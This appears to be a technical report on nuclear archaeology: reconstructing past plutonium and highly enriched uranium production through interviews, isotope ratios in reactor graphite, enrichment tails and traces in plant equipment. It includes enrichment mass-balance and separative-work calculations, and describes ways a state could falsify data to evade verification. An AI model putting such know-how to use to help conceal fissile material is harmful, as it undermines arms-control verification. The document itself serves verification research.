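In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the military head of the former weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released many documents it had withheld and blamed Kamel for everything that had gone wrong. When United Nations officials interviewed him in Jordan, he told them to get their contract interpreter out of the room because "He works for me!" Between 1994 and 1998 the inspectors made about 1,500 visits and interviews in Iraq, and they eventually judged its declaration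 largely complete. They reached that judgement by checking what people told them against seized documents, equipment and samples.

### What an interview can establish

Former staff remember routine practices most reliably. If four retired operators, questioned separately, all say that "corr." meant a correction still to be made, they are probably right, because they used the convention every day for years. They are much less likely to remember how much plutonium left the building in one week of 1971. Interviews are therefore more useful for interpreting recorded figures than for replacing missing ones.

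Honest witnesses also misremember. Kelley and the leader of the South African inspections both recall that a Norwegian inspector read the Afrikaans documents for the team. Kelley recalls the inspector saying that Afrikaans was close enough to Norwegian to understand. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript of former inspectors discussing their work, the team leader says that the Norwegian had lived for a long time in Mol, Belgium, where people speak Dutch, which resembles Afrikaans. Both explanations could be partly true, and the difference doesn't matter here, but a similar disagreement about why a reactor stood idle for three months could change a production estimate by several kilograms.

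Dishonest testimony is harder to deal with. A government that had falsified its books would choose its witnesses and could rehearse them, and the people best able to explain the accounts would often be the ones who had altered them. Others might stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues or fear of losing a pension. An admission that hurts the state's case therefore deserves more weight than a denial that helps it. Inspectors can also ask for details that a coached witness would not expect to need. One inspector in the PNNL transcript came to recognise the South African record-keepers by their idiosyncrasies, which the inspector did not think anyone could fake. Someone who really kept a log in 1982 ought to be able to explain such habits.

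Some questions may be off limits even with a willing witness. South Africa was otherwise open with inspectors, but it would not let them ask about its foreign suppliers because the answers could have led to prosecutions. Secrecy law creates a similar problem in nuclear-armed states, where a retired worker who described how much plutonium went into each part could be revealing a weapon's design. Secrecy law can also restrict inspectors. When Kelley and a French colleague examined the bomb drawings that Libya surrendered in 2004, security rules prevented them from saying publicly whether the drawings were accurate.

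### How old the operators are now

The dates when plants stopped production roughly indicate how much longer former staff can be interviewed. The estimates below give the 2026 ages of a junior operator who was 25 when production ended and a manager who was 45. They are calculated from the production end dates, not taken from a workforce survey.

| Production for weapons | Ended | Junior operator's age in 2026 | Manager's age in 2026 |
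|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, HEU | 1962 | 89 | 109 |
| United States, plutonium | 1988 | 63 | 83 |
| Soviet Union, HEU | late 1980s | about 63 | about 83 |
| South Africa, HEU | 1989 | 62 | 82 |
| China, plutonium | 1991 | 60 | 80 |
| United States, HEU | 1992 | 59 | 79 |
| France, plutonium | 1992 | 59 | 79 |

Except in Britain's HEU programme, most of the junior staff from the final years are probably still alive, and many have only recently retired. Their managers, who would know more about the accounts, are around 80. Witnesses to the early years are much scarcer. Someone who was 25 in 1965 is now 86, and a chief accountant who was 40 that year would be 101. Yet British reviewers had the least confidence in their records from before the mid-1960s, so hardly anyone can now explain the documents that most need it. Programmes still running, such as North Korea's, are also losing their earliest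 witnesses.

### Recording what staff know

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, films its experts explaining what one manager calls the "art and craft" of their work. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) reports that 646 employees retired and 3,353 joined in 2021 and 2022. About 2,000 people have taken an orientation course for new staff. These figures indicate a busy programme, but they don't measure whether someone who watches a retired machinist on video can do the machinist's job. Because the films are meant to train weapons workers, they may contain little about old production accounts.

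A former employee's most useful memory is sometimes that a record exists. Frank Gibbs, who oversaw the closure of Rocky Flats, remembered the value of its boxed archive and sent a colleague to retrieve it in the early 2000s, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The colleague scanned some of the technical reports but had to leave most of the archive behind. Gibbs returned to Los Alamos as a senior manager in 2018, and work to move the rest of the archive resumed in 2019. The laboratory records that he retired in October 2021.

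Inspectors' knowledge disappears too. The IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. According to Kelley, all the inspectors who went there have retired and many have died. The PNNL interviews preserve some of what they knew, including how they had samples of the South African records dated to check their authenticity. This is modest evidence that recording people's memories is worthwhile, though a few anecdotes cannot replace a working file. The Iraq inspectors did better with their documents. They digitised as much as they could of their archive, which included about 15,000 photographs. It is still accessible but contains few assessments of what the material meant.

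The obvious remedy for production records would be to have retired operators explain their old logbooks page by page, and to store the explanations with the originals. Reistad and colleagues suggest an easier step, paying attention to personnel records. These can show who wrote or looked after a document, so inspectors would at least know whom to look for.

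## Dismantled reactors and the evidence in their graphite

When a reactor's records and the people who could explain them are gone, analysts may still be able to estimate from the reactor itself how much plutonium it made. Most plutonium production reactors contain a large stack of graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more easily. The fuel sits in channels through the stack. Operators replaced the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stayed in place for the reactor's whole life, so neutrons from every load passed through it. The isotope ratio method, called GIRM when applied to graphite, uses the changes those neutrons caused to estimate lifetime plutonium production.

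### From an isotope ratio to a plutonium total

Even highly purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron, titanium and uranium. When one of their nuclei absorbs a neutron, it becomes a different isotope or a different element, so the proportions of the isotopes change. The size of the change depends on the neutron fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of the graphite over its life.

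Analysts compare two isotopes of an element instead of measuring the amount of one because the starting ratio is known (Gesh, 2004, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*). When a graphite block was new, its two boron isotopes were in their natural ratio, but nobody knows how much boron that particular block contained.

To get a sample, a team lowers a cutting tool into an empty fuel channel, cuts a plug of graphite about 1 centimetre across and 2 centimetres long from the wall, and records exactly where it came from. A laboratory cleans off any contamination and measures the isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass.

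Boron gives the simplest calculation. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls exponentially:

R = 0.248 × e^(−σΦ)

R is the measured ratio, 0.248 is the natural ratio and Φ is the fluence. The cross-section σ expresses how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and is about 2.83 × 10^−21 square centimetres in these conditions. In a sample from BEPO, an early British research reactor, the measured ratio was 0.0261. Solving for the fluence gives:

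Φ = ln(0.248 / 0.0261) / (2.83 × 10^−21) ≈ 8 × 10^20 neutrons per square centimetre

This hand calculation is fairly close to the published peak value for BEPO, 10 × 10^20.

About a tenth of the sample's original boron-10 was left. At ten times the fluence, only about one atom in six billion would remain, and even slight contamination could badly distort the measurement. If a millionth of the boron in the sample were fresh boron from the surroundings, it would contain far more boron-10 than had survived in the graphite, and the analyst would calculate a fluence of 49 × 10^20 instead of 80 × 10^20. For heavily irradiated reactors, analysts use titanium instead, because titanium-48 absorbs neutrons hundreds of times less readily than boron-10 and plenty of it survives. Uranium and plutonium isotopes are useful at both low and high fluence.

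Analysts then convert fluence into an estimate of plutonium production. The neutrons in the graphite come from fission in the nearby fuel, which also makes plutonium, so fluence and plutonium production rise together. Analysts use a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it to calculate how much plutonium corresponds to each isotope ratio. For the BEPO sample, the result was about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel length, counting all the fuel that had ever occupied that spot. A 6-metre channel with the same figure along its whole length would have made about 96 grams.

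A large core can have 2,000 channels, far too many to sample. But neutrons travel a long way in graphite, so fluence changes gradually across the core. Analysts can fit a smooth three-dimensional map to a few dozen local estimates, giving more weight to the most precise ones, and then add up the plutonium over the map.

Nearly all the isotopes used are stable or decay so slowly that a graphite sample cut in 2090 would give practically the same ratios as one cut today. The main exception is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years. About 9 percent of it is left after 50 years, so analysts who want to use it have to know when the reactor ran. Inspectors can still lose access to the graphite as workers seal the core, fill it in or take it apart.

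### The blind test at Trawsfynydd

Researchers from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the method between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a closed nuclear power station in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the team took 90 samples from the second of the station's two reactors. The operator told them how the reactor was built, fuelled and run, but withheld its plutonium figures until they had finished. Working largely from titanium, the team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, compared with the operator's figure of 3.633 tonnes.

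The agreement was much closer than the method's accuracy would suggest. The team had calculated a standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kilograms. An estimate with that error would come within 0.3 percent of the true figure only about one time in twenty. Either the team was lucky or its error calculation was too cautious, and one test is not enough to tell which. The graphite also contained so little titanium that the team had to correct statistically for a bias in the measurements.

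The method's accuracy depends on how much analysts know. An early study assumed about 30 samples, a single indicator element and very little information about how the reactor had run, and estimated an error of 7 percent. In 2002 Wood and colleagues recalculated the error with more realistic assumptions about the information available from Russian sites, and got 2.55 percent. By 2014 they put it below 2 percent for well-documented graphite reactors.

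### What sampling Russia's reactors could achieve

The graphite shows how much plutonium formed in the fuel, but inspectors want to know how much the state separated from it. Losses in reprocessing therefore add an error of their own. For their projection of a Russian sampling programme, Wood and colleagues combined the 2.55 percent with 2 percent for reprocessing:

√(2.55² + 2²) ≈ 3.2 percent

That comes to 0.63 tonnes out of an estimated 19.5 for the largest producer, the ADE-4 reactor at Seversk in Siberia. The total for 13 reactors is 145 tonnes, with an error of 1.45 tonnes, or 1 percent, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out. The present uncertainty is about 8 tonnes.

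The 1 percent figure holds only if the errors are independent from one reactor to the next, which is doubtful. In the 2002 calculation, uncertain cross-sections alone contributed 2.4 percent, nearly all of the 2.55 percent. If analysts used the same inaccurate cross-section for every reactor, it would skew all 13 estimates in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel. The total error would then be about 3.6 tonnes. Reactors at the same site may also have sent their fuel to the same reprocessing plant, so errors in the losses could be correlated too. If every error were shared, the total would be uncertain by 3.2 percent, or 4.7 tonnes.

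Wood and colleagues conceded in 2002 that the estimates would not be completely independent, but noted that the isotope ratios would be. Measuring several elements should also help, since each has its own cross-section. It seems safest to treat 1 percent as the best case, though even the worst case would be a clear improvement on 8 tonnes.

A smaller error also narrows the range of dates on which a disarming state could reach zero. That range is roughly the width of the error band divided by the rate of disposal. Suppose a state disposes of 1.5 tonnes a year:

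- An error of 8 tonnes either way gives 16 / 1.5, or about 11 years.
- An error of 4.7 tonnes gives about 6 years.
- An error of 1.45 tonnes gives about 2 years.

The same effect explains the drop mentioned earlier, from more than a decade to about three years, in the projection for Russia with the fuller disposal schedule.

### How decommissioning reduces access

Trawsfynydd is also an example of how access to a reactor's graphite shrinks. In summer 2022 an American team returned to sample the station's other reactor in a joint exercise with the British operator. Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor*, report that workers had by then removed the machinery for lifting the plugs out of the access tubes above the core and put a weatherproof roof over the reactor. The roof left no room to pull out plugs of the normal height. Shorter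 plugs made 16 of the 241 tubes usable, and the team sampled through four of them: one at the centre, two at the edge and one in between.

The team collected 48 samples in five weeks, working 12 to 20 metres below the floor and aiming to fix each position to within 6 millimetres. Half were for an American estimate of the reactor's total energy output, and half were to help Britain plan the dismantling. At the average rate of 3.5 samples a day, cutting the 30 samples assumed in the early accuracy study would take about nine days, plus time to set up and pack. The exercise showed that samples could still be collected 32 years after shutdown, but it was not another blind test of accuracy. The 24 American samples, from four channels, would also constrain a map of the core less than the 90 samples of the 1990s did.

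The United States made much of its plutonium in nine graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. It is enclosing eight of them in "cocoons" for up to 75 years while their radioactivity decays, according to a newsletter from the Energy Communities Alliance, a group of communities near American nuclear sites. The graphite stays inside the cocoons. ENR's *Largest Defunct Nuclear Reactor at Hanford Prepared for Storage* describes how crews demolished the N Reactor building down to its shield walls, removed the equipment, and installed a new roof and remote sensors, at a cost of $65 million.

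In their 2014 paper, Wood and colleagues proposed a demonstration at Hanford's K East reactor, which ran from 1955 to 1971. They wrote that sampling was technically possible at any of the Hanford reactors but would be much cheaper before enclosure, which was only about 12 months away at K East. That period lasted years longer than they expected, because crews finished the steel enclosure only in 2022, according to the Department of Energy. It is unclear whether anyone took graphite samples before then.

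The K East enclosure allows inspections every five years, so the core is still partly accessible. But even without a cocoon, sampling one Hanford reactor in 1995 would have cost nearly $1 million, partly because crews would have had to remove metal liners from the fuel channels. The Trawsfynydd samples cost about $146,000.

The easiest Hanford cores to reach now are probably those of K West and the B Reactor. K West is the only one of the eight still awaiting enclosure. Nuclear News' *Hanford exhaust stack demolished* (2026) reports that workers have knocked down its 175-foot exhaust stack to make room for the heavy equipment that will demolish the old fuel storage basin next. The B Reactor, the world's first full-scale plutonium production reactor, is part of a national historical park.

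When Wood and colleagues reviewed Russia's production reactors in 2002, the graphite cores of those already closed were intact and the fuel channels were easy to reach. At one reactor, workers had poured concrete over the top of the graphite, but the researchers thought a sampling team could get around it. Filling the core itself is a more serious obstacle, because the sampling tool needs an open channel. Russia shut down its last production reactor in 2010, and in 2015 it finished entombing EI-2, one of the Seversk reactors, with a clay-based filling.

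That reactor accounts for about 7.5 of the 145 tonnes in the Russian projection. If inspectors could not sample it and knew its output only to within 20 percent, the error for that reactor alone would be 1.5 tonnes. The error in the Russian total would then rise from 1.45 to about 2.1 tonnes, even if inspectors had full access to the other twelve. Being unable to sample a few reactors could therefore undo much of the benefit of sampling the rest.

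Britain now plans to dismantle Trawsfynydd sooner than it once intended. A block of graphite keeps its isotope ratios after workers remove it, but to estimate production from those ratios, analysts also need to know where in the core the block sat. In a textbook reactor shaped like a bare cylinder, the neutron flux at the centre is about 3.6 times the core average, so treating a central block as typical would lead analysts to overestimate production more than threefold. Real reactors have flatter flux profiles, so the error would be smaller, but unlabelled blocks would still be far less useful than a standing core.

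Cutting samples before demolition, recording their positions and storing them would be a cheap precaution. The laboratory work could wait for decades, since the isotope ratios do not change. Some suitable graphite already exists. The American researchers developed the method on archived pieces from Hanford's C Reactor and France's G2 reactor, and in the late 1990s Russian researchers took hundreds of samples from three Seversk reactors to plan their dismantling. Wood and colleagues judged the Russian samples adequate for GIRM. Foreign inspectors who did not witness the cutting would have to trust the labels, so they would probably want to watch it and seal the samples themselves.

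France and China might have the most to gain in relative terms. Outside estimates of their weapons plutonium are uncertain by about 17 percent for France and 21 percent for China. If China's production reactors are still intact, even an estimate accurate to 7 percent would reduce the uncertainty about its stock from 0.6 tonnes to roughly 0.2. But dismantling work was already under way more than a decade ago at Marcoule, where France made its weapons plutonium.

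### Reactors without graphite

Some production reactors, including the five at Savannah River in South Carolina, slow their neutrons with heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Wood and colleagues estimate that heavy-water reactors have made more than 100 tonnes of plutonium worldwide, compared with more than 250 tonnes from graphite reactors. Operators can drain and replace heavy water, so it does not provide a lifetime record as graphite does. Analysts have to look for traces in metal parts that stayed in the core, such as the tubes that held the fuel.

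Researchers had applied the method to metal from research reactors by the mid-2000s. *Final Report on Isotope Ratio Techniques for Light Water Reactors* (Gerlach, Gesh and colleagues, 2009) extended it to light-water reactors, the type used in most nuclear power stations, and researchers completed a first proof of principle for heavy-water reactors in 2012. In November 2021 an American team and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories practised collecting metal samples from the interior pipes of Canada's NRX reactor, which closed in 1992 after 45 years. According to NNSA (2021), which runs the American team, the purpose was to verify the reactor's operating history. The team used a purpose-built tool and prepared with help from the reactor's decommissioning staff. None of this work was a blind test on a full-sized heavy-water production reactor, so the method's accuracy there is much less certain.

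Metal evidence is also easier to lose than graphite, because scrap dealers may want metal tubes but there is little demand for a thousand tonnes of radioactive graphite. If workers cut up the permanent metal parts and melt them down with other scrap, analysts can no longer sample them or tell where in the reactor the metal came from. At Savannah River, the Department of Energy had filled two of the reactors, P and R, with grout by 2011, which keeps the metal on site but makes it very hard to reach.

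Heavy-water reactors present another difficulty, because operators often used them to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of nuclear weapons. They put lithium in the core, where it absorbed neutrons that might otherwise have made plutonium. Two reactors could therefore have the same neutron fluence in their metal parts but very different plutonium totals. Inspectors would need to measure additional isotopes or consult operating records to tell the difference.

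### What could distort the estimate

Accidents and repairs can mislead analysts even when nobody intends to deceive them. Russian operators lined their fuel channels with graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick and replaced them from time to time. A sample from a sleeve would reflect only the neutron exposure since the last replacement, so analysts would greatly underestimate production. The sampling team can avoid this by cutting several centimetres into the permanent block behind the sleeve.

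Cooling water also leaked into several Russian cores. It may have brought in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the graphite look less irradiated than it was. In a few cases fuel melted into the graphite, so uranium and plutonium can't be used as indicators there. Wood and colleagues considered these problems serious but solvable, since teams could sample undamaged parts of the core.

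A state that wanted to hide plutonium would have trouble altering the graphite. Gesh points out that only neutrons can change the isotope ratios. Extra irradiation would make production look higher, so to make it look lower, the state would have to replace blocks or contaminate them with natural impurities. Replacement blocks would stand out because fluence should vary smoothly from one block to the next. Contamination would have to alter the boron, titanium and uranium so that all three indicated the same false fluence.

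It would be easier to lie about the reactor. Analysts need to know its dimensions, temperatures and fuel to convert isotope ratios into plutonium, and much of that information would come from the state. The 2002 calculation shows how far an error in each quantity could change the result:

| Error in the information | Largest change in the plutonium estimate |
|---|---|
| Graphite temperature, by 100°C | 2.6% |
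| Fuel burnup at discharge, by 100 megawatt-days per tonne | 2.2% |
| Coolant temperature, by 100°C | 2.1% |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel, by 0.1 percentage points | 0.85% |
| Fuel temperature, by 100°C | 0.5% |

If Russia misstated the graphite temperature by 100°C at every reactor, the total could be wrong by as much as 3.8 tonnes, enough for more than 900 weapons. If it falsified all five figures by these amounts, each in the direction most useful to it, the total could be off by about 8 percent, or 12 tonnes, which is more than the present uncertainty.

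As a partial defence, inspectors could measure the core's dimensions themselves, compare temperatures with the reactor's design and cooling system, and check whether different elements gave the same answer. But Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, find that incomplete knowledge of a reactor's history and uncertain cross-sections can affect estimates significantly, which could make it hard to tell whether an estimate matches a state's declaration. The method depends much less on the state than a logbook does, but it still depends on it to some extent.

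Samples from declared reactors also cannot reveal an undeclared one. A hidden 50-megawatt reactor running 70 percent of the time for ten years would make about 128 kilograms of plutonium, enough for some 30 weapons, and leave no trace in the graphite of other reactors. In Russia, that amount would be smaller than even the best-case error of 1.45 tonnes. In a country with a small programme, it could be most of the plutonium. To find such a reactor, inspectors would have to look for other traces, such as unexplained uranium purchases or reprocessing waste that does not match the declared fuel.

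## Demolished enrichment plants and their depleted uranium

Past HEU production is harder to reconstruct than past plutonium production, mainly because no part of an enrichment plant accumulates a simple record of how much HEU the plant has made. Neutrons in a graphite reactor permanently change the graphite, roughly in proportion to the plutonium that forms nearby. In an enrichment plant, uranium hexafluoride, a gas of uranium and fluorine, passes through centrifuges or porous barriers and flows out again. The same machines can also make reactor fuel one year and HEU the next.

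A demolished enrichment plant still leaves behind about 180 kilograms of depleted uranium (tails) for every kilogram of weapon-grade HEU it produced. Most proposals for checking HEU production have started with these tails.

### From tails to a quantity of HEU

All the uranium that enters a plant leaves as either product or tails, apart from small losses. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the percentage of uranium-235 in each. Then:

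F = P + T

f × F = p × P + t × T

Solving for the product gives:

P = T × (f − t) / (p − f)

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight. If a plant enriched it to 93 percent and left 1,000 kilograms of tails at 0.2 percent, it made:

1,000 × (0.711 − 0.2) / (93 − 0.711) ≈ 5.5 kilograms of HEU

If the tails assay, the percentage of uranium-235 left in the tails, was 0.21 percent rather than 0.20 percent, the HEU estimate falls to 5.4 kilograms per tonne of tails. A 5 percent error in the assay thus causes a 2 percent error in the HEU estimate. For 100,000 tonnes of tails, that is about 11 tonnes of HEU, enough for more than 700 weapons at 15 kilograms each.

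Analysts also need to know the enrichment of the product, which they cannot work out from the weight and assay of the tails. The same 1,000 kilograms of tails could have come from making about 220 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent.

### Using uranium-234 to identify the product

Natural uranium also contains about 54 parts per million of uranium-234. This isotope is even lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment removes it from the tails even faster. Fetter showed that the amount left depends on how far the plant enriched its product. To make HEU, a plant sends the gas through many more stages above the feed point than it needs for reactor fuel, and the gas that flows back down contains less uranium-234. For tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235, Fetter calculated these values:

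| Enrichment of the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.27 |
| 4% | 7.02 |
| 20% | 6.52 |
| 60% | 6.42 |
| 90% | 6.405 |

Tails from producing weapon-grade uranium contain about 9 percent less uranium-234 than tails from producing fuel enriched to 4 percent. Mass spectrometers can easily detect this difference, since they can measure isotope shares to 0.1 percent or better. But the uranium-234 share of the tails changes by only about 0.2 percent between product enrichments of 60 and 90 percent. Sharp (2013) calculated in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* that measurements accurate to 0.1 percent would give the mass of 90 percent HEU only to within 13 percent, compared with 1 percent for 4 percent fuel. This uncertainty matters less than it seems, because 6.4 kilograms of HEU at 80 percent contains almost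 exactly as much uranium-235 as 5.5 kilograms at 93 percent.

A bigger problem is that the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies by more than 10 percent between ores. If a plant made fuel enriched to 4 percent from ore with 9 percent less uranium-234 than average, its tails would look like those from weapon-grade production.

Sharp tested the method on 5,000 sets of simulated tails, some from producing 4 percent fuel and some from producing 93 percent HEU, without assuming that inspectors knew which ore had been used. With the narrower of two published ranges for natural uranium, the test identified every set correctly. With the wider range, it misidentified roughly a quarter of the sets of each type. Inspectors could reduce these errors by measuring leftover feed or a sample of the product.

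The weight of the tails provides a second check. By the standard formulas, a small plant performing 15,000 SWU a year would leave about 11.5 tonnes of tails annually if it made 93 percent HEU, and about 14.8 tonnes if it made 4 percent fuel. Sharp found that inspectors could tell the two apart if they knew the plant's capacity to within 10 percent, but often could not if the weight of the yearly tails was also uncertain by 10 percent. Sharp warned that knowing the capacity even to within 10 percent could be extremely hard, because the machines' performance is usually secret.

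### Mixed, re-enriched and missing tails

These results apply to a small plant with one feed, one product and all its tails still in storage. The American programme was much more complicated. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Portsmouth, Ohio, made HEU from low-enriched uranium supplied by a third plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Paducah often used uranium that had already been through a reactor, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium and some uranium-236, an isotope that forms during irradiation. The plants sometimes withdrew several products at once, which left tails with an intermediate uranium-234 content that many combinations of products could explain. Inspectors could therefore establish that a declaration was possible without being able to confirm it.

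Re-enrichment does more damage to this evidence because it changes the uranium-234 content of the tails again. Operators often feed old tails back into a plant to extract more uranium-235. Suppose a plant made weapon-grade HEU and left tails at 0.3 percent uranium-235, and the operator later stripped them to 0.2 percent to recover uranium of natural grade. By Fetter's equations, the new tails would contain about 6.9 parts per million of uranium-234. An inspector who took them for first-run tails would conclude that the plant had been making reactor fuel at about 5 percent. Analysts could allow for the second run if they had good records of a single batch, but they would have much more trouble if the operator had mixed tails from different years and plants.

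According to Sharp, Paducah re-enriched more than half of its relevant tails, and operators also re-enriched substantial portions of the tails from the other two American plants, often as mixtures. Sharp thought the Soviet Union and Russia had probably gone further, because their stock of tails was about the same size as the American one even though they had made more HEU. According to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the uranium industry, Russia also has foreign tails, because the West European companies Urenco and Eurodif sent tails there for re-enrichment from 1996 and the remainder stayed for further stripping.

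In 2008 the United States finished building two plants to convert its remaining half a million tonnes of tails from hexafluoride into a more stable oxide. Conversion does not change the uranium isotopes, but it removes the decay products that could show when a batch left the enrichment plant. Without those dates, inspectors could not match a cylinder to a period of operation, and in a programme that size the tails would become nearly useless as evidence. Sharp expected this to happen by about 2033.

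Some tails also leave storage for other uses. Sharp estimated that manufacturers of depleted uranium munitions might have used up to 10 percent of the American stock. A state could falsely cite such uses to account for tails it had hidden. Hiding the tails from a tenth of all American HEU production would involve some 19,000 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill more than a thousand large storage cylinders. But producing 15 kilograms of HEU, enough for one weapon, leaves only 2.7 tonnes of tails, which would not fill a single cylinder.

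A cheat could doctor the tails instead of hiding them. Mixing two parts of tails from making weapon-grade HEU with one part of tails from making 1 percent enriched uranium would give the same uranium-234 content as tails from making 4 percent enriched fuel. However, the mixture would weigh 50 percent more than the HEU tails alone, and the extra tails would have to come from somewhere that inspectors were not checking.

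### The sources of the Russian uncertainty

Even perfect tails would do little to settle the largest open question, which is how much HEU the Soviet Union made. The estimate of 1,250 ± 120 tonnes comes from Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*. Podvig pieced together the capacity of the four Soviet enrichment plants over time, added up the separative work to the end of 1987, and subtracted what had gone into other products:

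400 million SWU − 107 million for power reactors and exports − 28.5 million for naval fuel − 0.5 million for research reactors = 264 million SWU

To convert this into HEU, analysts use a function that assigns a value to uranium according to its share of uranium-235, x, written here as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the mass of that material. Podvig assumed that the Soviet plants used uranium recovered from plutonium production, with 0.667 percent uranium-235, and left tails averaging 0.265 percent. On those assumptions, one kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes about 211 SWU, so 264 million SWU yields about 1,250 tonnes.

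Podvig thought the average tails assay lay between 0.25 and 0.3 percent. The same separative work would produce about 1,220 tonnes of HEU at 0.25 percent and 1,320 tonnes at 0.3 percent, because a plant that leaves more uranium-235 in the tails needs less work for each kilogram of HEU. In the earlier example, a higher assay lowered the HEU estimate because the mass of the tails was fixed instead of the separative work.

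The tails assay still contributes only 40 tonnes of error, compared with about 110 tonnes from separative work and how that work was divided among products. Wood and colleagues therefore expected perfect tails assays to reduce the total error by only 7 to 10 tonnes.

Most of the uncertainty about separative work comes from not knowing when the Soviet plants modernised their equipment. If an upgrade added 2 million SWU a year and an analyst dated it one year too early, the analyst would overestimate HEU production by about 9.5 tonnes, enough for more than 600 weapons.

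Better evidence of separative work would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. Wood and colleagues considered a method that could establish total separative work to within 1 percent. Even then, doubts about other products would leave the separative work spent on HEU uncertain by nearly 10 million SWU. They equated this with about 20 tonnes of HEU, but at 211 SWU per kilogram it is about 47 tonnes. With the tails error included, the total uncertainty would be about 60 tonnes, half the present figure. Perfect tails assays would then reduce it by about 15 tonnes.

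The United States published its yearly separative work and tails assays decades ago, so outsiders can check its HEU declaration. One such check, *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (von Hippel, 2011), starts from the natural uranium the government bought, which contained about 1,800 tonnes of uranium-235. Subtracting unused stocks leaves about 1,495 tonnes that should have gone into production. The declared HEU and plutonium, with their associated tails, would have needed about 1,469 tonnes. Von Hippel noted that the match was closer than the uncertainties justified. All the figures came from the same government, but it released the purchase and separative work data long before the HEU declaration, so officials are less likely to have adjusted one to fit the other.

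### Traces inside the machines

Russia has published no comparable figures, so researchers have looked for physical traces of separative work in the equipment.

Uranium hexafluoride corrodes the metal inside a centrifuge and leaves uranium in the corrosion layer. The layer's average isotope mix could indicate the average enrichment of the gas, and changes in the mix with depth could distinguish one production campaign from the next. By 2014 Wood and colleagues had completed proof-of-principle measurements for both uses. In one experiment they exposed a sample to two different batches of depleted hexafluoride, one after the other, and found the two isotope mixes at different depths, with a blurred zone between them.

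Neither measurement shows how much uranium passed through the machine. The researchers hoped to estimate that from thorium and protactinium, which form as uranium decays, but this was still only a concept. They also warned that the corrosion layer might eventually stop taking up uranium. In *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021) add that the layers require extremely delicate handling and that temperature and water vapour affect them. In related work, *A Proof of Principle Nuclear Forensics Technique for Determining 235U Enrichment*, Collins, Fitzpatrick and colleagues looked for traces of uranium-235 on pieces of steel storage cylinders, but these had held natural uranium, so the technique was not tested on HEU.

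Connick and colleagues proposed using gaskets instead. Plants can seal the joints between centrifuges and pipes with gaskets made of PTFE (Teflon). Uranium emits alpha particles, which break the plastic's long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more readily, so a damaged sample releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234, which becomes more concentrated as enrichment rises.

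The researchers irradiated PTFE film with helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, from an accelerator. They took 10 to 20 measurements at each dose, fitted a curve, and used it to estimate the heat released after a year's exposure to uranium at different enrichments:

| Uranium in the pipe for one year | Heat released on solidifying (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 5% enriched | 20.5 |
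| 20% enriched | 22.9 |
| 90% enriched | 27.3 |

The differences were statistically clear. Alpha particles penetrate only about 20 micrometres into the plastic, so the undamaged material just below can be used for comparison. The researchers cut irradiated samples into slices about 1 micrometre thick and found that the damaged slices released about 30 joules per gram and the deeper ones about 12. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because the slices cooled much faster. The depth pattern would also make forgery harder, because an ion beam from one direction leaves a different profile from a gas that emits particles in all directions.

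Inspectors cannot tell from a single gasket whether a plant made a little highly enriched uranium or a lot of low-enriched uranium. But the plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 percent enriched uranium as 90 percent enriched uranium to cause the same damage to the gasket, and inspectors could ask where all that uranium went. Samples from several points in the plant would also help distinguish the two cases.

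The 2021 experiments irradiated new film with an accelerator and did not test gaskets from a working plant. The dose depends on how much gas was in the pipe and for how long, so hexafluoride sitting in an idle pipe would cause the same damage as gas flowing through it. Analysts could turn a dose into a quantity of HEU only if they knew the plant's layout, pressures and flow rates, and whether anyone had replaced the gasket.

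Gaseous diffusion plants, which pumped uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, made more than half of the world's HEU. Philippe and Glaser's *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (2014) proposed studying the solid uranium that collects in the barriers when moist air leaks in. The uranium's isotopes could show where a barrier had been in the plant, and dating individual particles could show when the plant had run. The paper modelled the method for the French plant at Pierrelatte but did not test it on real barriers.

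The weight of the deposits would be a poor guide to production. At Pierrelatte, barriers from the plant's first few years had collected 40 to 80 milligrams of one uranium compound per tube per year, at least 300 times what the model predicted. Philippe and Glaser concluded that the plant had not been working as designed.

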